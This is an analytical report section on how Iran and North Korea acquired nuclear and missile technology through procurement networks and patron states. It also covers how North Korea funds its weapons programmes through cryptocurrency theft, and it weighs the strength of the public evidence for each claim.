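### Iran's university buyers and Chinese suppliers

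Iran also bought equipment without Khan's help. Its Physics Research Centre, founded in 1989, advised the defence ministry. In 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security published an analysis of about 1,600 telexes from around 1990, which buyers and suppliers used before email. They show the centre ordering equipment through the purchasing office of a university in Tehran, so a foreign supplier would have seen an ordinary academic customer.

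The IAEA asked about the same centre's purchases, which included balancing machines, mass spectrometers, magnets and equipment for handling fluorine. These all have civilian uses, but together they look relevant to enrichment. Iran replied that the equipment was for a university laboratory where the head of the centre worked as a professor. It showed inspectors some vacuum equipment at a university, but in January 2006 it declined to let them interview the professor, according to the reports that Annan forwarded.

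The telexes are strong evidence that a defence body was buying through a university, because they can show what a buyer wanted and whose name was on the order. They are weaker evidence of how much the purchases contributed to enrichment, since many enquiries lead to no sale and equipment that does arrive may have more than one use. Iran said several of these attempts had failed.

Iran has recently bought sodium perchlorate from China for its missiles. The chemical has civilian uses but is also a raw material for the oxidiser in most solid missile fuel. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that two Iranian ships were due to carry more than 1,000 tonnes of it from China. That October CNN, citing European intelligence sources, reported that another 2,000 tonnes had arrived since the UN sanctions returned in September.

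Reports of this kind are good evidence that a cargo existed and of where it went, but they do not show whether the Chinese government approved the sales. The shipments could be anything from ordinary trade to government assistance. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 NPFRA* (2026), an assessment of how weapons programmes raise and move money, describes Chinese people and companies as playing a growing part in sanctions evasion.

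### North Korea's trading companies

North Korea buys through state trading companies, which belong to the army, the ruling party or the Cabinet and deal in both ordinary and forbidden goods. John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT spent three years interviewing defectors who had worked for these companies. They studied the companies as businesses, asking how managers found partners, paid for goods and moved them. The Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016) is a transcript of the event where they presented the results.

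Walsh described how North Korea's buying operation had changed. Its managers used to work near the border, perhaps making day trips into China, and old freighters delivered many of the goods. From about 2009, managers settled in Chinese cities with their families and learned how the local market worked. China's premier visited Pyongyang in October 2009 and signed economic agreements, which Chinese firms took as permission to trade. North Korea was also selling coal to China at high prices, and its companies kept large sums from those sales in China.

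Those savings explain the study's best-known finding, that sanctions made North Korea better at buying. New sanctions made its business riskier for Chinese middlemen, who asked for higher commissions. North Korea's trading companies could afford them, and the higher commissions attracted more capable firms, with better contacts and their own arrangements for transport and finance. In Hong Kong, for example, one manager obtained advanced Japanese medical equipment through a local company that bought it in its own name.

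But Park and Walsh also found that large Chinese financial firms that wanted to do business in New York or Zurich began hiring staff to help them avoid North Korean customers. Sanctions seem to have driven away firms with a lot to lose abroad and attracted specialists willing to take the risk.

Jonathan Pollack, a Korea specialist at Brookings, objected at the same event that the interviews were few, dated from 2014, and depended on the defectors' credibility. He also asked whether North Korea could keep paying higher commissions indefinitely. China's economy was growing fast throughout the period, so North Korean buyers might have found better partners even without sanctions. Park himself described the story as one of globalisation. Former managers can explain how they worked and why their costs rose, but they cannot know what their companies would have bought without sanctions.

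### Mapping the network

*North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, maps the organisations, people, ships and aircraft that helped North Korea evade sanctions. It uses published records, including 12 years of reports by the UN Panel of Experts. It then calculates which members of the network authorities should have removed to disrupt it most, and compares that list with those actually under sanctions.

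Authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in procurement and transport, and nearly two-fifths of those that earned money. Mallory and colleagues estimate that governments may have needed to sanction about a hundred more. The activity reached almost 140 countries, but China and Russia together accounted for just over half of the cases the UN detected between 2010 and 2022.

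This method covers far more of the network than a few dozen interviews could. But the map shows only past activity that investigators detected, and they may have looked harder in some countries than in others. Removing a broker does lasting damage only if North Korea struggles to replace him, and Park and Walsh's interviews suggest that North Korea can pay to attract a better one. More encouragingly, Park said that only a small number of North Koreans do this work, and that a newcomer needs time to learn the market.

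### Foreign parts in a missile

Wreckage provides evidence that does not depend on testimony. On 2 January 2024, Ukrainian authorities recovered the remains of a North Korean ballistic missile, probably a short-range KN-23 or KN-24, after an attack on Kharkiv. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, examined the remains and counted more than 290 foreign electronic components of 50 models, mostly from the navigation system.

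The missile's components bore the marks of 26 companies from eight countries and territories, according to Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024). Three-quarters of the components were linked to companies incorporated in the United States, 16% to European companies and 9% to Asian ones. Half carried a readable date code, and more than three-quarters of those dates fell between 2021 and 2023. North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023, so at most about ten months passed between its assembly and its recovery.

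The supply continued. Conflict Armament Research later examined the remains of four more missiles, from attacks on Ukraine in July and August 2024. One had a 2024 production mark, and some parts in the wreckage dated from 2023 and 2024 (*North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine*, 2024).

These parts show that North Korea still uses foreign electronics and can obtain recent ones despite sanctions. They could have reached North Korea without American firms selling to it, because commercial components pass through many distributors, which the investigators had not yet traced. Navigation parts from short-range missiles also reveal little about how North Korea makes warheads or enriches uranium. Such components are cheap, small and sold in huge numbers, so they are much easier to buy unnoticed than the AI chips now under export control.

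### Weak enforcement or futile sanctions

Several former officials argued at a congressional hearing in July 2017 that governments had never seriously enforced the sanctions on North Korea, so this record does not show that sanctions cannot stop a determined buyer. The House Committee on Financial Services published the hearing as *Restricting North Korea's Access to Finance* (2018).

Anthony Ruggiero, a former Treasury official, testified that only 2% of UN sanctions on North Korea and 12% of American ones targeted the foreigners who helped it. He said North Korea had moved at least $2.2 billion through the US financial system between 2009 and 2017 with the help of Chinese banks. William Newcomb, a former member of the UN panel, said it usually took several years for half of UN members to report that they had carried out a new resolution.

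Newcomb also described how politics protected individual companies. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2013, governments proposed 43 names for UN sanctions and China accepted three. One rejected name was Pan Systems Pyongyang, which later proved to be a North Korean intelligence front that sold military radios. In 2025, RAND researchers were still recommending that governments dismantle the company's network.

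This evidence changes how to read Park and Walsh's main finding. A middleman gains from a higher commission only if it exceeds his expected loss from punishment, meaning the chance of being punished multiplied by what he would lose. When few Chinese firms face penalties, each new round of sanctions raises what they can charge more than it raises their risk. Regular prosecutions could reverse that. Park and Walsh's summary for the Belfer Center's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* seminar also concluded that parts of the programme would still need foreign goods, and that sanctions to block them could be improved.

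It is less clear that better enforcement would have stopped either programme. Congressman Ed Royce told the hearing that American action against Banco Delta Asia, a bank that handled North Korean money, had left the regime without the hard currency to continue its work. The Treasury took that action in 2005, but North Korea still carried out its first nuclear test the next year.

Ruggiero's model was Iran, where he credited sanctions with bringing the government to negotiate. But getting a government to negotiate doesn't stop it from buying equipment, and Iran installed thousands of centrifuges under those same sanctions. Sanctions also came too late to prevent Khan's sales to Iran. To prevent those, governments would have needed to impose stricter export controls or arrest him when the Dutch first had the chance.

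Enforcement also depends on countries with other priorities. Elizabeth Rosenberg, another former Treasury official, told the hearing that China would put pressure on North Korea only to serve its own interests. China has sometimes acted, as in 2016, when it detained the head of a large trading company in the border city of Dandong. *In China's Shadow*, a report published shortly before by C4ADS and the Asan Institute, had used trade data to trace North Korea's business partners. Park welcomed the arrest but was unsure whether the report had prompted it.

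Stronger sanctions might have made both programmes slower and more expensive. But a forecast about another regime should start from how governments enforce sanctions in practice, and a regime with a powerful trading partner can expect much weaker enforcement than the rules require.

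## Help from other governments

A friendly government can supply a sanctioned state with technology and training, as well as overlook its smuggling. Training produces people who can run a programme. A civilian reactor gives those people practice and gives the state a reason to buy nuclear equipment, though it normally comes with inspections. An army can use a complete weapon, such as a missile, as soon as it arrives, and engineers can take one apart and copy it. Weapon-specific technology, such as a warhead design, has almost no other use. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to classify as civilian or military because they can make fuel for power stations as well as material for bombs.

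North Korea and Iran received several of these kinds of help. No government is known to have given either of them a nuclear weapon or a complete plant for making fissile material.

### Soviet training and Egyptian missiles

North Korean scientists began training in 1956 at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. Under a 1959 agreement, the Soviet Union helped set up the research centre at Yongbyon and supplied a small research reactor, which started up in 1965. The reactor was useful for teaching and making medical isotopes, but far too small to supply an arsenal.

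North Korea itself built the reactor that made its plutonium, following the design of Calder Hall, a 1950s British reactor whose details Britain had published. That type runs on natural uranium, so North Korea needed no enrichment plant to fuel it. The Soviet Union mostly contributed people who knew how to build and run such a reactor. It also acted as a restraint, pressing North Korea to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2006 report on North Korea's dealings with Pakistan.

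North Korea's missile programme started with a few Soviet Scud-B missiles, which have a range of about 300 km. Egypt, which had fallen out with Moscow, gave it the missiles around 1980. In the usual account, set out in Joseph Bermudez's *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (1999), North Korean engineers took them apart, copied them and test-fired their own version in 1984. They then enlarged the design into the Nodong, which can reach Japan.

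In *Characterizing the North Korean Nuclear Missile Threat* (2012), a study for RAND, the German rocket engineer Markus Schiller doubted that North Korea had reverse-engineered its missiles without help. Engineers who copy a missile have to work out the right alloys, tolerances and assembly methods, and they normally find their mistakes when test flights fail. North Korea flew very few missiles before it began selling them. Schiller concluded that Soviet or Russian engineers had probably done much of the work, or that many of the parts had come from Soviet stocks.

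Some Russian engineers were willing to work for North Korea, which nearly recruited a group of them with good salaries in the early 1990s, according to *Pakistan and North Korea* (2002), a briefing from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. But Russia stopped the group from leaving, and the attempt does not show how much earlier recruits had contributed. North Korea could also have learned from launches by its customers, such as Iran, which fired dozens of North Korean Scuds at Iraqi cities in 1988. If Russian engineers did work on the missiles after the Soviet Union collapsed, they were probably private employees, so their work would count as recruitment rather than help from another government.

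### Chinese and Russian supplies to Iran

China was Iran's most useful nuclear supplier after the revolution. It signed cooperation agreements in 1985 and 1990 and helped build the nuclear centre at Isfahan. According to *An Assessment of Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Gerardi and Aharinejad, 1995), fifteen Iranian engineers reportedly studied reactor design in China under a secret accord. China also supplied a very small research reactor and a desktop calutron, a device that separates isotopes with magnets. IAEA inspectors who saw the calutron in 1992 said it could not enrich uranium.

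In 1991 China sent Iran about 1,800 kg of uranium compounds, including 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran did not declare the shipment to the IAEA. It used some of the material to practise conversion, the process that turns mined uranium into this gas, and later admitted feeding 1.9 kg of the gas into test centrifuges. The shipment let Iran test its centrifuges before it could make the gas in quantity.

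China had also agreed to help Iran build a conversion plant, but in 1997, under pressure from the United States, it promised to cancel the project. Iran Watch reports that by then China appears to have given Iran a blueprint, along with design information and test reports for equipment. Iran built the plant itself at Isfahan, and by 2015 it had produced 550 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride there.

In January 1995 Russia made an $800 million agreement with Iran to take over the half-built German power station at Bushehr and train 500 Iranian technicians in Russia. The two sides also committed to negotiate later over a centrifuge plant. The United States objected, and in May President Yeltsin agreed to drop the centrifuges and a uranium mine from the deal. The centrifuge proposal was probably the closest Iran came to getting an enrichment plant from another government.

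The Bushehr power station itself did little to give Iran the option of building nuclear weapons. It could in principle produce enough plutonium for about 35 weapons a year, according to Iran Watch, but Iran would need a plant to extract it. Russia supplies the fuel and has agreed to take it back after use, and the IAEA inspects the reactor. Iran Watch argues that the project mattered more as a cover for obtaining equipment that nobody would have sold Iran separately. The United States also suspected Russia of helping to design the heavy-water reactor at Arak. Iran has admitted only that it had some foreign help.

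The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a detonation system suitable for a nuclear device. Press reports named him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, who said his work was on using explosives to make tiny industrial diamonds. No public evidence shows that Russia's government approved his work.

Outside help sometimes failed to produce a usable technology. Starting before the revolution, at least four foreign suppliers helped Iran try to enrich uranium with lasers. The laboratory experiments reached an average enrichment of eight or nine per cent, but the equipment could not run continuously and made only about a gram an hour. Iran dismantled the equipment before telling the IAEA about the work, and centrifuges remained its only means of enriching uranium in quantity.

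### North Korean missiles in Iran

North Korea helped Iran's missile programme more than any one government helped its nuclear programme. During Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, North Korea sold it Scud missiles and the means to produce them. In the 1990s it supplied the Nodong missile, which Iran used as the basis for the Shahab-3. Iran first flew the Shahab-3 in July 1998, three months after Pakistan tested its own version of the Nodong, the Ghauri. The three missiles look so alike that many analysts believe the countries coordinated their development from about 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iranians and Pakistanis also reportedly watched North Korea's first launch of a longer-range rocket in August 1998.

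Iran later went beyond the technology it had bought. It developed the Shahab-3 into the longer-range Ghadr, and in 2008 it tested the Sejjil, a solid-fuelled missile of similar range that had no North Korean equivalent at the time. Some contact with North Korea continued, and the US Treasury said in January 2016 that Iranian technicians had travelled there to work on a large rocket booster. Reports of nuclear cooperation between the two countries have circulated for years, but no public evidence confirms them.

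### Pakistani centrifuges for North Korean missiles

Pakistan could enrich uranium by the 1980s, but it lacked a reliable way to deliver a bomb to most of India. It had planned to use American F-16s until the United States cut off military aid because of Pakistan's nuclear work. China sold it M-11 missiles, which carry 500 kg about 300 km, so they could reach only western India. American pressure discouraged China from selling anything with a longer range. North Korea's Nodong missile can carry 700 to 1,000 kg farther than 1,000 km.

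Pakistan and North Korea had traded conventional weapons since the 1970s, and their engineers had met in Iran while both countries were helping it fight Iraq. The purchase also suited A. Q. Khan, whose laboratory enriched Pakistan's uranium. A rival organisation, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, had taken the lead in designing weapons and was handling the Chinese missiles, so a North Korean missile gave Khan's laboratory a project of its own.

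Pakistani officials went to see a Nodong prototype in 1992, and engineers attended its test launch in May 1993. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited Pyongyang that December. In late 1995, North Korean marshal Choe Gwang came to Pakistan and arranged a missile deal, according to IISS. Estimates of the number of missiles range from 12 to 25. Cargo flights between the two countries rose from about three a month in the autumn of 1997 to about nine in January 1998. A North Korean crew was there to help when Pakistan fired the Ghauri missile that April.

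Sanctions on Khan's laboratory and the North Korean seller followed but did not end the trade. In 1999 Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship whose papers listed water purification equipment. They found missile parts bound for Pakistan and 22 technical manuals for Scud-type missiles.

Pakistan had trouble paying for all this. In 1996 its foreign reserves fell to $773 million, enough for about three weeks of imports. But it had centrifuges, which North Korea had good reason to want. The 1994 Agreed Framework had frozen North Korea's plutonium reactor, and a centrifuge plant would be easier to hide. North Korea had probably been interested in centrifuges since at least 1987, when it reportedly bought a furnace suitable for centrifuge work from a West German company.

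A Pakistani official involved in the investigation of Khan said North Korea had ordered centrifuge components from 1997 to 2000. Estimates of what it received differ about a hundredfold. A Japanese report gave a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 rotors, while Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, that it received nearly two dozen centrifuges. That many machines would have served as samples to copy, while 3,000 rotors would have equipped a small plant. According to the CIA, North Korea began its centrifuge programme in 2000 and was seeking large quantities of materials the next year. This fits the lower figure better, since a country with thousands of finished rotors would have less need for the metal to make them.

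### Whether Pakistan's government approved

Nobody seriously disputes that Pakistan's government bought missiles from North Korea, but there is dispute over whether it also approved the transfer of centrifuges to North Korea and whether they were payment for the missiles. Musharraf said Pakistan had paid with money, and Pakistani officials have always maintained that Khan sold nuclear technology on his own.

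IISS found it implausible that one man had exported the nuclear technology on his own. It argued that the military supervised the nuclear scientists, that it would hardly have bought a missile for nuclear use without a careful review, and that the decision to export nuclear technology was too grave for one man to make. But the review would have concerned the missiles, and a government that understood how grave the export was would also have had a strong reason to forbid it. The supervision is the strongest point, because centrifuges are bulky and had to leave the country by air, so the military would probably have noticed them.

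Khan later contradicted his 2004 confession. In 2008 he told the Associated Press that the army had supervised the loading of used centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000, and that Musharraf must have consented (Fox News, 2015). He said friends had persuaded him to take the blame in return for his freedom, which he never got. He was under house arrest at the time and his wife was going to court to end it, so he had a motive to implicate others. He also said that security officials, not he, used to be at the airport, so his account of the loading is not first-hand.

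Other evidence suggests corruption. In 2000, after American officials raised suspicions, Pakistani investigators found large deposits in the personal bank accounts of scientists at Khan's laboratory. In 2011, the Washington Post published a letter, supplied by Khan and supposedly from a North Korean official, that described a $3 million payment to Pakistan's army chief in the 1990s. The general called the letter a forgery.

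Musharraf's memoir casts doubt on the official account. He wrote that in 1999, when he headed the army, he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts had come to Pakistan posing as missile engineers and were getting secret briefings. Khan still ran his laboratory until March 2001. Some senior officers therefore probably knew or suspected what was happening and let it continue, perhaps for money and perhaps to get the missiles. There is no public proof of a formal decision to trade centrifuges for missiles. Either way, the official missile trade made the sales much easier, because it gave North Korean engineers a reason to be in Pakistan and gave both sides regular cargo flights.

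Pakistan's help gave North Korea a second way to produce fissile material, by enriching uranium as well as making plutonium. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall that it said held 2,000 working centrifuges. If Musharraf's figure is right, North Korea made nearly all of those machines itself or bought them elsewhere.

### The engines of 2017

North Korea's progress in 2017 revived the argument about Soviet help. Most of its 2016 launches of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, had failed. In 2017 it flew a new missile of that class, the Hwasong-12, and then its first ICBM, the Hwasong-14. Both used a different and more powerful engine than the Musudan.

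Michael Elleman, a former missile engineer at IISS, argued in *The Secret to North Korea's ICBM Success* (August 2017) that no country could have developed such an engine so quickly. Using photographs and videos of ground tests and launches, he estimated the engine's thrust and compared the engine with known ones that burn similar propellants. The best match was the RD-250, a Soviet engine from the 1960s made at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine. He concluded that North Korea had probably acquired engines through illicit channels in Russia or Ukraine. Ukraine had already jailed two North Koreans for trying to obtain missile secrets there.

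Ukraine's government and the factory denied supplying anything. Ukrainian officials said the factory had made the engines for Russian space rockets and had stopped in 2001, which suggested that Russia was the likelier source. American intelligence officials told Reuters that North Korea probably did not rely on imported engines and could make its own. Other analysts noted that the RD-250 has two combustion chambers fed by one pump, while the North Korean engine had one chamber. Adapting the RD-250 to a single chamber required a redesign, which takes more skill than installing a stolen engine.

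These positions are closer than they look, because a resemblance in photographs is fairly good evidence of a design's origin but poor evidence of where a particular engine was made. North Korea might have obtained drawings, a few samples or some experienced engineers years earlier and then learned to build the engine. It has since flown larger ICBMs whose engines have two or four similar chambers, and these would be hard to supply from a small smuggled stock. Elleman did not accuse either government of approving a transfer, so even if he was right about the origin, the engines would be a case of illicit procurement and weak evidence of how much North Korea needed a patron.

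### Russia since 2023

Russia supported UN sanctions on North Korea until it needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine. North Korea began supplying it in September 2023. The best public account is *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which replaced the UN panel. One member country reported that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million shells and rockets for a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025.

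North Korea has also sent Russia more than 16,000 soldiers since October 2024. South Korean military intelligence puts their casualties at over 6,100, including at least 2,000 dead, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub* (2026). The evidence for what Russia has given in return varies widely in strength.

| Russian help | Public evidence |
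|---|---|
| Military training for North Korean troops | Both governments acknowledged the deployment in April 2025; a monitoring country described the training |
| Refined oil far above the UN limit | Reported by the monitoring team |
| At least one Pantsir air defence vehicle, and jamming equipment | Reported by one monitoring country |
| Data on how North Korean missiles perform in combat | Reported by one monitoring country; press reports of improved accuracy are consistent with it |
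| Reactor or other technology for a nuclear-powered submarine | Suspected, with no public proof |

The missile data may be the most valuable item supported by some evidence. North Korea test-fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between 2006 and 2017. It gave Russia at least 100 in 2024 alone, and Russia fired them at Ukraine, against real air defences. Reports on where they landed would give North Korean engineers almost as many results from one year as they had gathered between 2006 and 2017. But the team's members are mostly allies of Ukraine, and they have not published the intelligence behind the claim.

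The most worrying possibility is that Russia supplied technology for North Korea's nuclear-powered submarine. North Korea has nearly finished the outside of the 8,700-ton vessel, but South Korean intelligence said in December 2026 that it was unclear whether a working reactor was inside. Shin Jong-woo, a South Korean defence analyst, found insufficient evidence of Russian help but could not rule it out, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says* (2026). The Kremlin has either denied giving North Korea military technology or declined to comment.

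Peter Roberts, a British defence researcher, told the UK Parliament in February 2026 that Russia had already traded away its missile knowledge and was now potentially offering submarine expertise (Höller, 2026, *Experts worry about nuclear quid pro quo in Russia-North Korea alliance*). Other analysts doubt that Russia would share such closely guarded secrets.

Two developments in autumn 2026 suggest, but do not prove, deeper cooperation between Russia and North Korea. In October the EU sanctioned Russian entities for allegedly contributing to North Korea's weapons programmes (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026) reported in November that the agreement covers Russia's highest level of secrecy. Russia would need such an agreement before sharing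 reactor designs, but it could instead be meant to protect secrets the two armies share while fighting on the same side.

Russia also pays North Korea in money. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* (2026) reports the monitoring team's estimate that Russia's drone industry may employ as many as 25,000 North Koreans. The team thinks North Korean workers in all countries earned their government up to $800 million in a year. North Korea can spend that money on its weapons programmes even if Russia never shares a reactor design.

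### Statistical studies of assistance

North Korea and Iran are only two cases, but the political scientist Matthew Kroenig looked for a pattern across many countries in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He listed cases of "sensitive" nuclear assistance since 1951, which included help with designing or building a weapon, large transfers of weapon-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He then compared countries year by year, allowing for differences such as wealth and security threats, and found that those that had received sensitive help were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggested that such help lets a state skip design stages, learn from more experienced scientists, save money and attract less attention.

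Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) argues more broadly that even peaceful nuclear help spreads weapons. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced military threats. He argues that civilian projects leave a country with trained staff and equipment, which make a bomb look cheaper and more achievable when its leaders feel in danger.

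Critics replied that a signed agreement may lead to a power station, a few scholarships or nothing at all, and that a government which already wants a bomb may sign agreements because it wants one. Kroenig held that sensitive help was what mattered. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Bushehr fits well with Miller's argument that a power programme adds technical capacity but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

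Kroenig's finding has weaknesses too. Only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two cases can change the result. Suppliers may also choose to help countries that are already determined and capable, so success attributed to the help may be due to the recipient's own effort. The dispute over Pakistan affects the data because Kroenig counts Khan's transfers as assistance from the Pakistani state. Alexander Montgomery argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign help can even slow a programme whose staff lack the skill to absorb it.

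Neither North Korea nor Iran fits Kroenig's pattern neatly. North Korea had plutonium before Pakistan helped it to enrich uranium. Iran received sensitive help from the 1980s onwards and is not known to have built a weapon. The studies support the conclusion that help with enrichment or reprocessing makes a bomb easier to build, but they cannot show how many years it saved either country.

### How much the two states relied on patrons

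Both states relied heavily on other governments at first and much less later. The Soviet Union trained North Korea's first nuclear specialists, and Egypt supplied Scud missiles for it to copy. China provided uranium and a plant design that helped Iran overcome an early obstacle, and North Korea supplied Iran's first medium-range missile. Without this help, the programmes would probably have taken years longer. But the help was piecemeal, partly because American pressure led China and Russia to withhold the largest items, and the recipients had to fill the gaps themselves.

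The governments that helped had their own quarrels with Washington or urgent needs. North Korea did especially well because it could offer missiles that Pakistan and Iran could not easily buy elsewhere and, later, shells and soldiers for Russia. Those governments needed such help because of wars or rivalries that North Korea had not created. A regime with nothing comparable to offer, or whose potential partners are at peace, could expect much less help.

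## Theft by computer intrusion

North Korea has paid its suppliers and partners in missiles, shells, soldiers and cash, and over the past decade its hackers have stolen much of the cash. This money can buy whatever somebody is willing to sell. The hackers also break into defence companies and research institutes to copy technical documents, which save weapons engineers time if they can understand the designs and build from them. The thefts of money are much better documented, because a bank notices when money is missing, whereas a company may not notice that a file has been copied, since the original is still there.

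### From banks to cryptocurrency

In February 2016 hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank and sent orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer nearly $1 billion from its account there. The New York bank held back most of the orders, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of that disappeared through casinos. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer with taking part.

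A bank can query a large transfer or try to recall it, but a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed. Owners move cryptocurrency by signing transactions with a secret key, so anyone who controls the key can move the money. A network of computers records each transfer on a public ledger, called a blockchain. North Korea began to concentrate on cryptocurrency around 2017, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Sanctions were tightening, and the exchanges where people buy and store the coins were growing fast with poor security. North Korea's foreign intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, formed a special team for the purpose. The UN's expert panel counted at least five successful attacks on exchanges in 2017 and 2018 (Carnegie Endowment, 2019).

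The thefts have since become far larger. The monitoring team put them at at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. One theft in February 2025, from the Dubai exchange Bybit, made up about 85% of the nine-month figure. The hackers probably posed as recruiters to get into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They then altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, and the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The total for all of 2025 passed $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

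On about 29 October 2026, Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $6.3 billion in a theft. It closed for several days and replaced the coins from its reserves. The company first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and later found other points of entry. Within days the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, puts suspected North Korean thefts since 2021 at more than $13 billion, so Binance alone accounts for nearly half. Income from theft is so uneven that a government can save a windfall but cannot count on another the next year.

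### How investigators attribute a theft

Because the ledger is public, investigators can start from the addresses that received the stolen coins and follow every later transfer. They look for places where the coins are combined with funds whose history they already know. After the Bybit theft, an independent investigator known as ZachXBT found that the thieves had mixed some of the proceeds with coins from an earlier theft at another exchange, Phemex. The FBI attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea five days after it happened. Investigators also compare the malicious software and servers used in different intrusions, and governments add unpublished intelligence.

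The ledger shows addresses but not names. It can be strong evidence that the same people handled the money from two thefts, but it is weaker evidence of whom those people work for. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes its coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. He thinks observers who believe they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. A launderer who worked for several gangs could also mix their takings, which would make a link between two thefts weaker evidence than it appeared that the same gang committed both.

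Estimates of how much North Korea steals each year change as investigators revise which thefts they attribute to it. Chainalysis first estimated that North Korea stole just over $1 billion in 2023, and a year later cut that estimate to about $660 million. For 2024 it counted $1.34 billion, somewhat more than the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which included only thefts that its member governments could attribute with a high degree of certainty. Those governments are the United States and its allies, but private companies that trace the same coins reach broadly similar results. Even if the total for a given year is wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars, North Korea has still stolen large sums overall.

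### What North Korea keeps

Sellers of machine tools mostly want ordinary money, so the thieves have to convert the cryptocurrency they steal. They usually swap it for types that are harder to freeze, spread it over many addresses and blockchains, and sell it to traders, often in China, who pay in cash or through bank accounts. The monitoring team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work. Some of the money doesn't need converting, because North Korean officials have used stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) in deals for military equipment and for copper, which goes into ammunition.

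The thieves lose some of the money because exchanges and governments freeze it and launderers take a cut. The share frozen varies widely. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said that less than 4% of the money had been frozen. After the Binance theft, American investigators began freezing coins within minutes. By 23 November the United States had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, about 46% of the total, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Most of that had not yet gone back to its owner. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described Binance's recovery of $28 million in early December as the first major one.

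The launderers' cut is not public. If they charged 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the Binance theft would have left North Korea with roughly:

($6.3 billion − $2.9 billion) × 0.80 ≈ $2.7 billion

That is close to a year of the country's recorded trade with China. But the calculation holds only if North Korea bears the loss from every freeze. If Barnhart is right, it bears the loss only from early freezes, because once it has sold the coins, the buyers bear any further loss. They would presumably offer less for the next batch.

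Speed was important to the Binance thieves. Elliptic, another tracing company, counted about 40,000 transactions across 12,000 addresses within days, as the money moved to a new address every 25 seconds. Less experienced thieves can end up with almost nothing. In March 2024, hackers who were probably North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million from the online game Munchables. They could not move such a large sum off its blockchain quickly. They converted about $6,000 and returned the rest the next day.

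### What the money pays for

In 2022 Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said that cyber theft paid for up to a third of North Korea's missile programme, and in 2023 she said about half. The UN panel's report of March 2024 cited one government's estimate that theft paid for 40% of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes. None of these figures came with a published calculation, and it is unclear what counts as the cost of a programme. North Korea pays its soldiers, builders and uranium miners in its own currency. It needs dollars or yuan mainly for things it cannot make, so theft could supply a large share of the foreign currency spent on weapons and a much smaller share of their total cost.

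The estimates cover the share of the programme that theft pays for, so they don't show how much of the stolen money goes to weapons. North Korea could fund half its missiles with a fraction of what it steals and spend the rest on other things, such as housing.

The evidence that weapons bodies get the money is mostly about which organisations the hackers and IT workers answer to. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that nearly all the workers it studied answer to bodies under UN sanctions for their part in the weapons programmes. The ministry that runs the Yongbyon nuclear centre has its own IT teams in China. So does a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, whose front company there also buys parts for drones. The bureau therefore both earns money and buys weapons materials, possibly with that money, which is about as close as the public evidence comes to a direct link.

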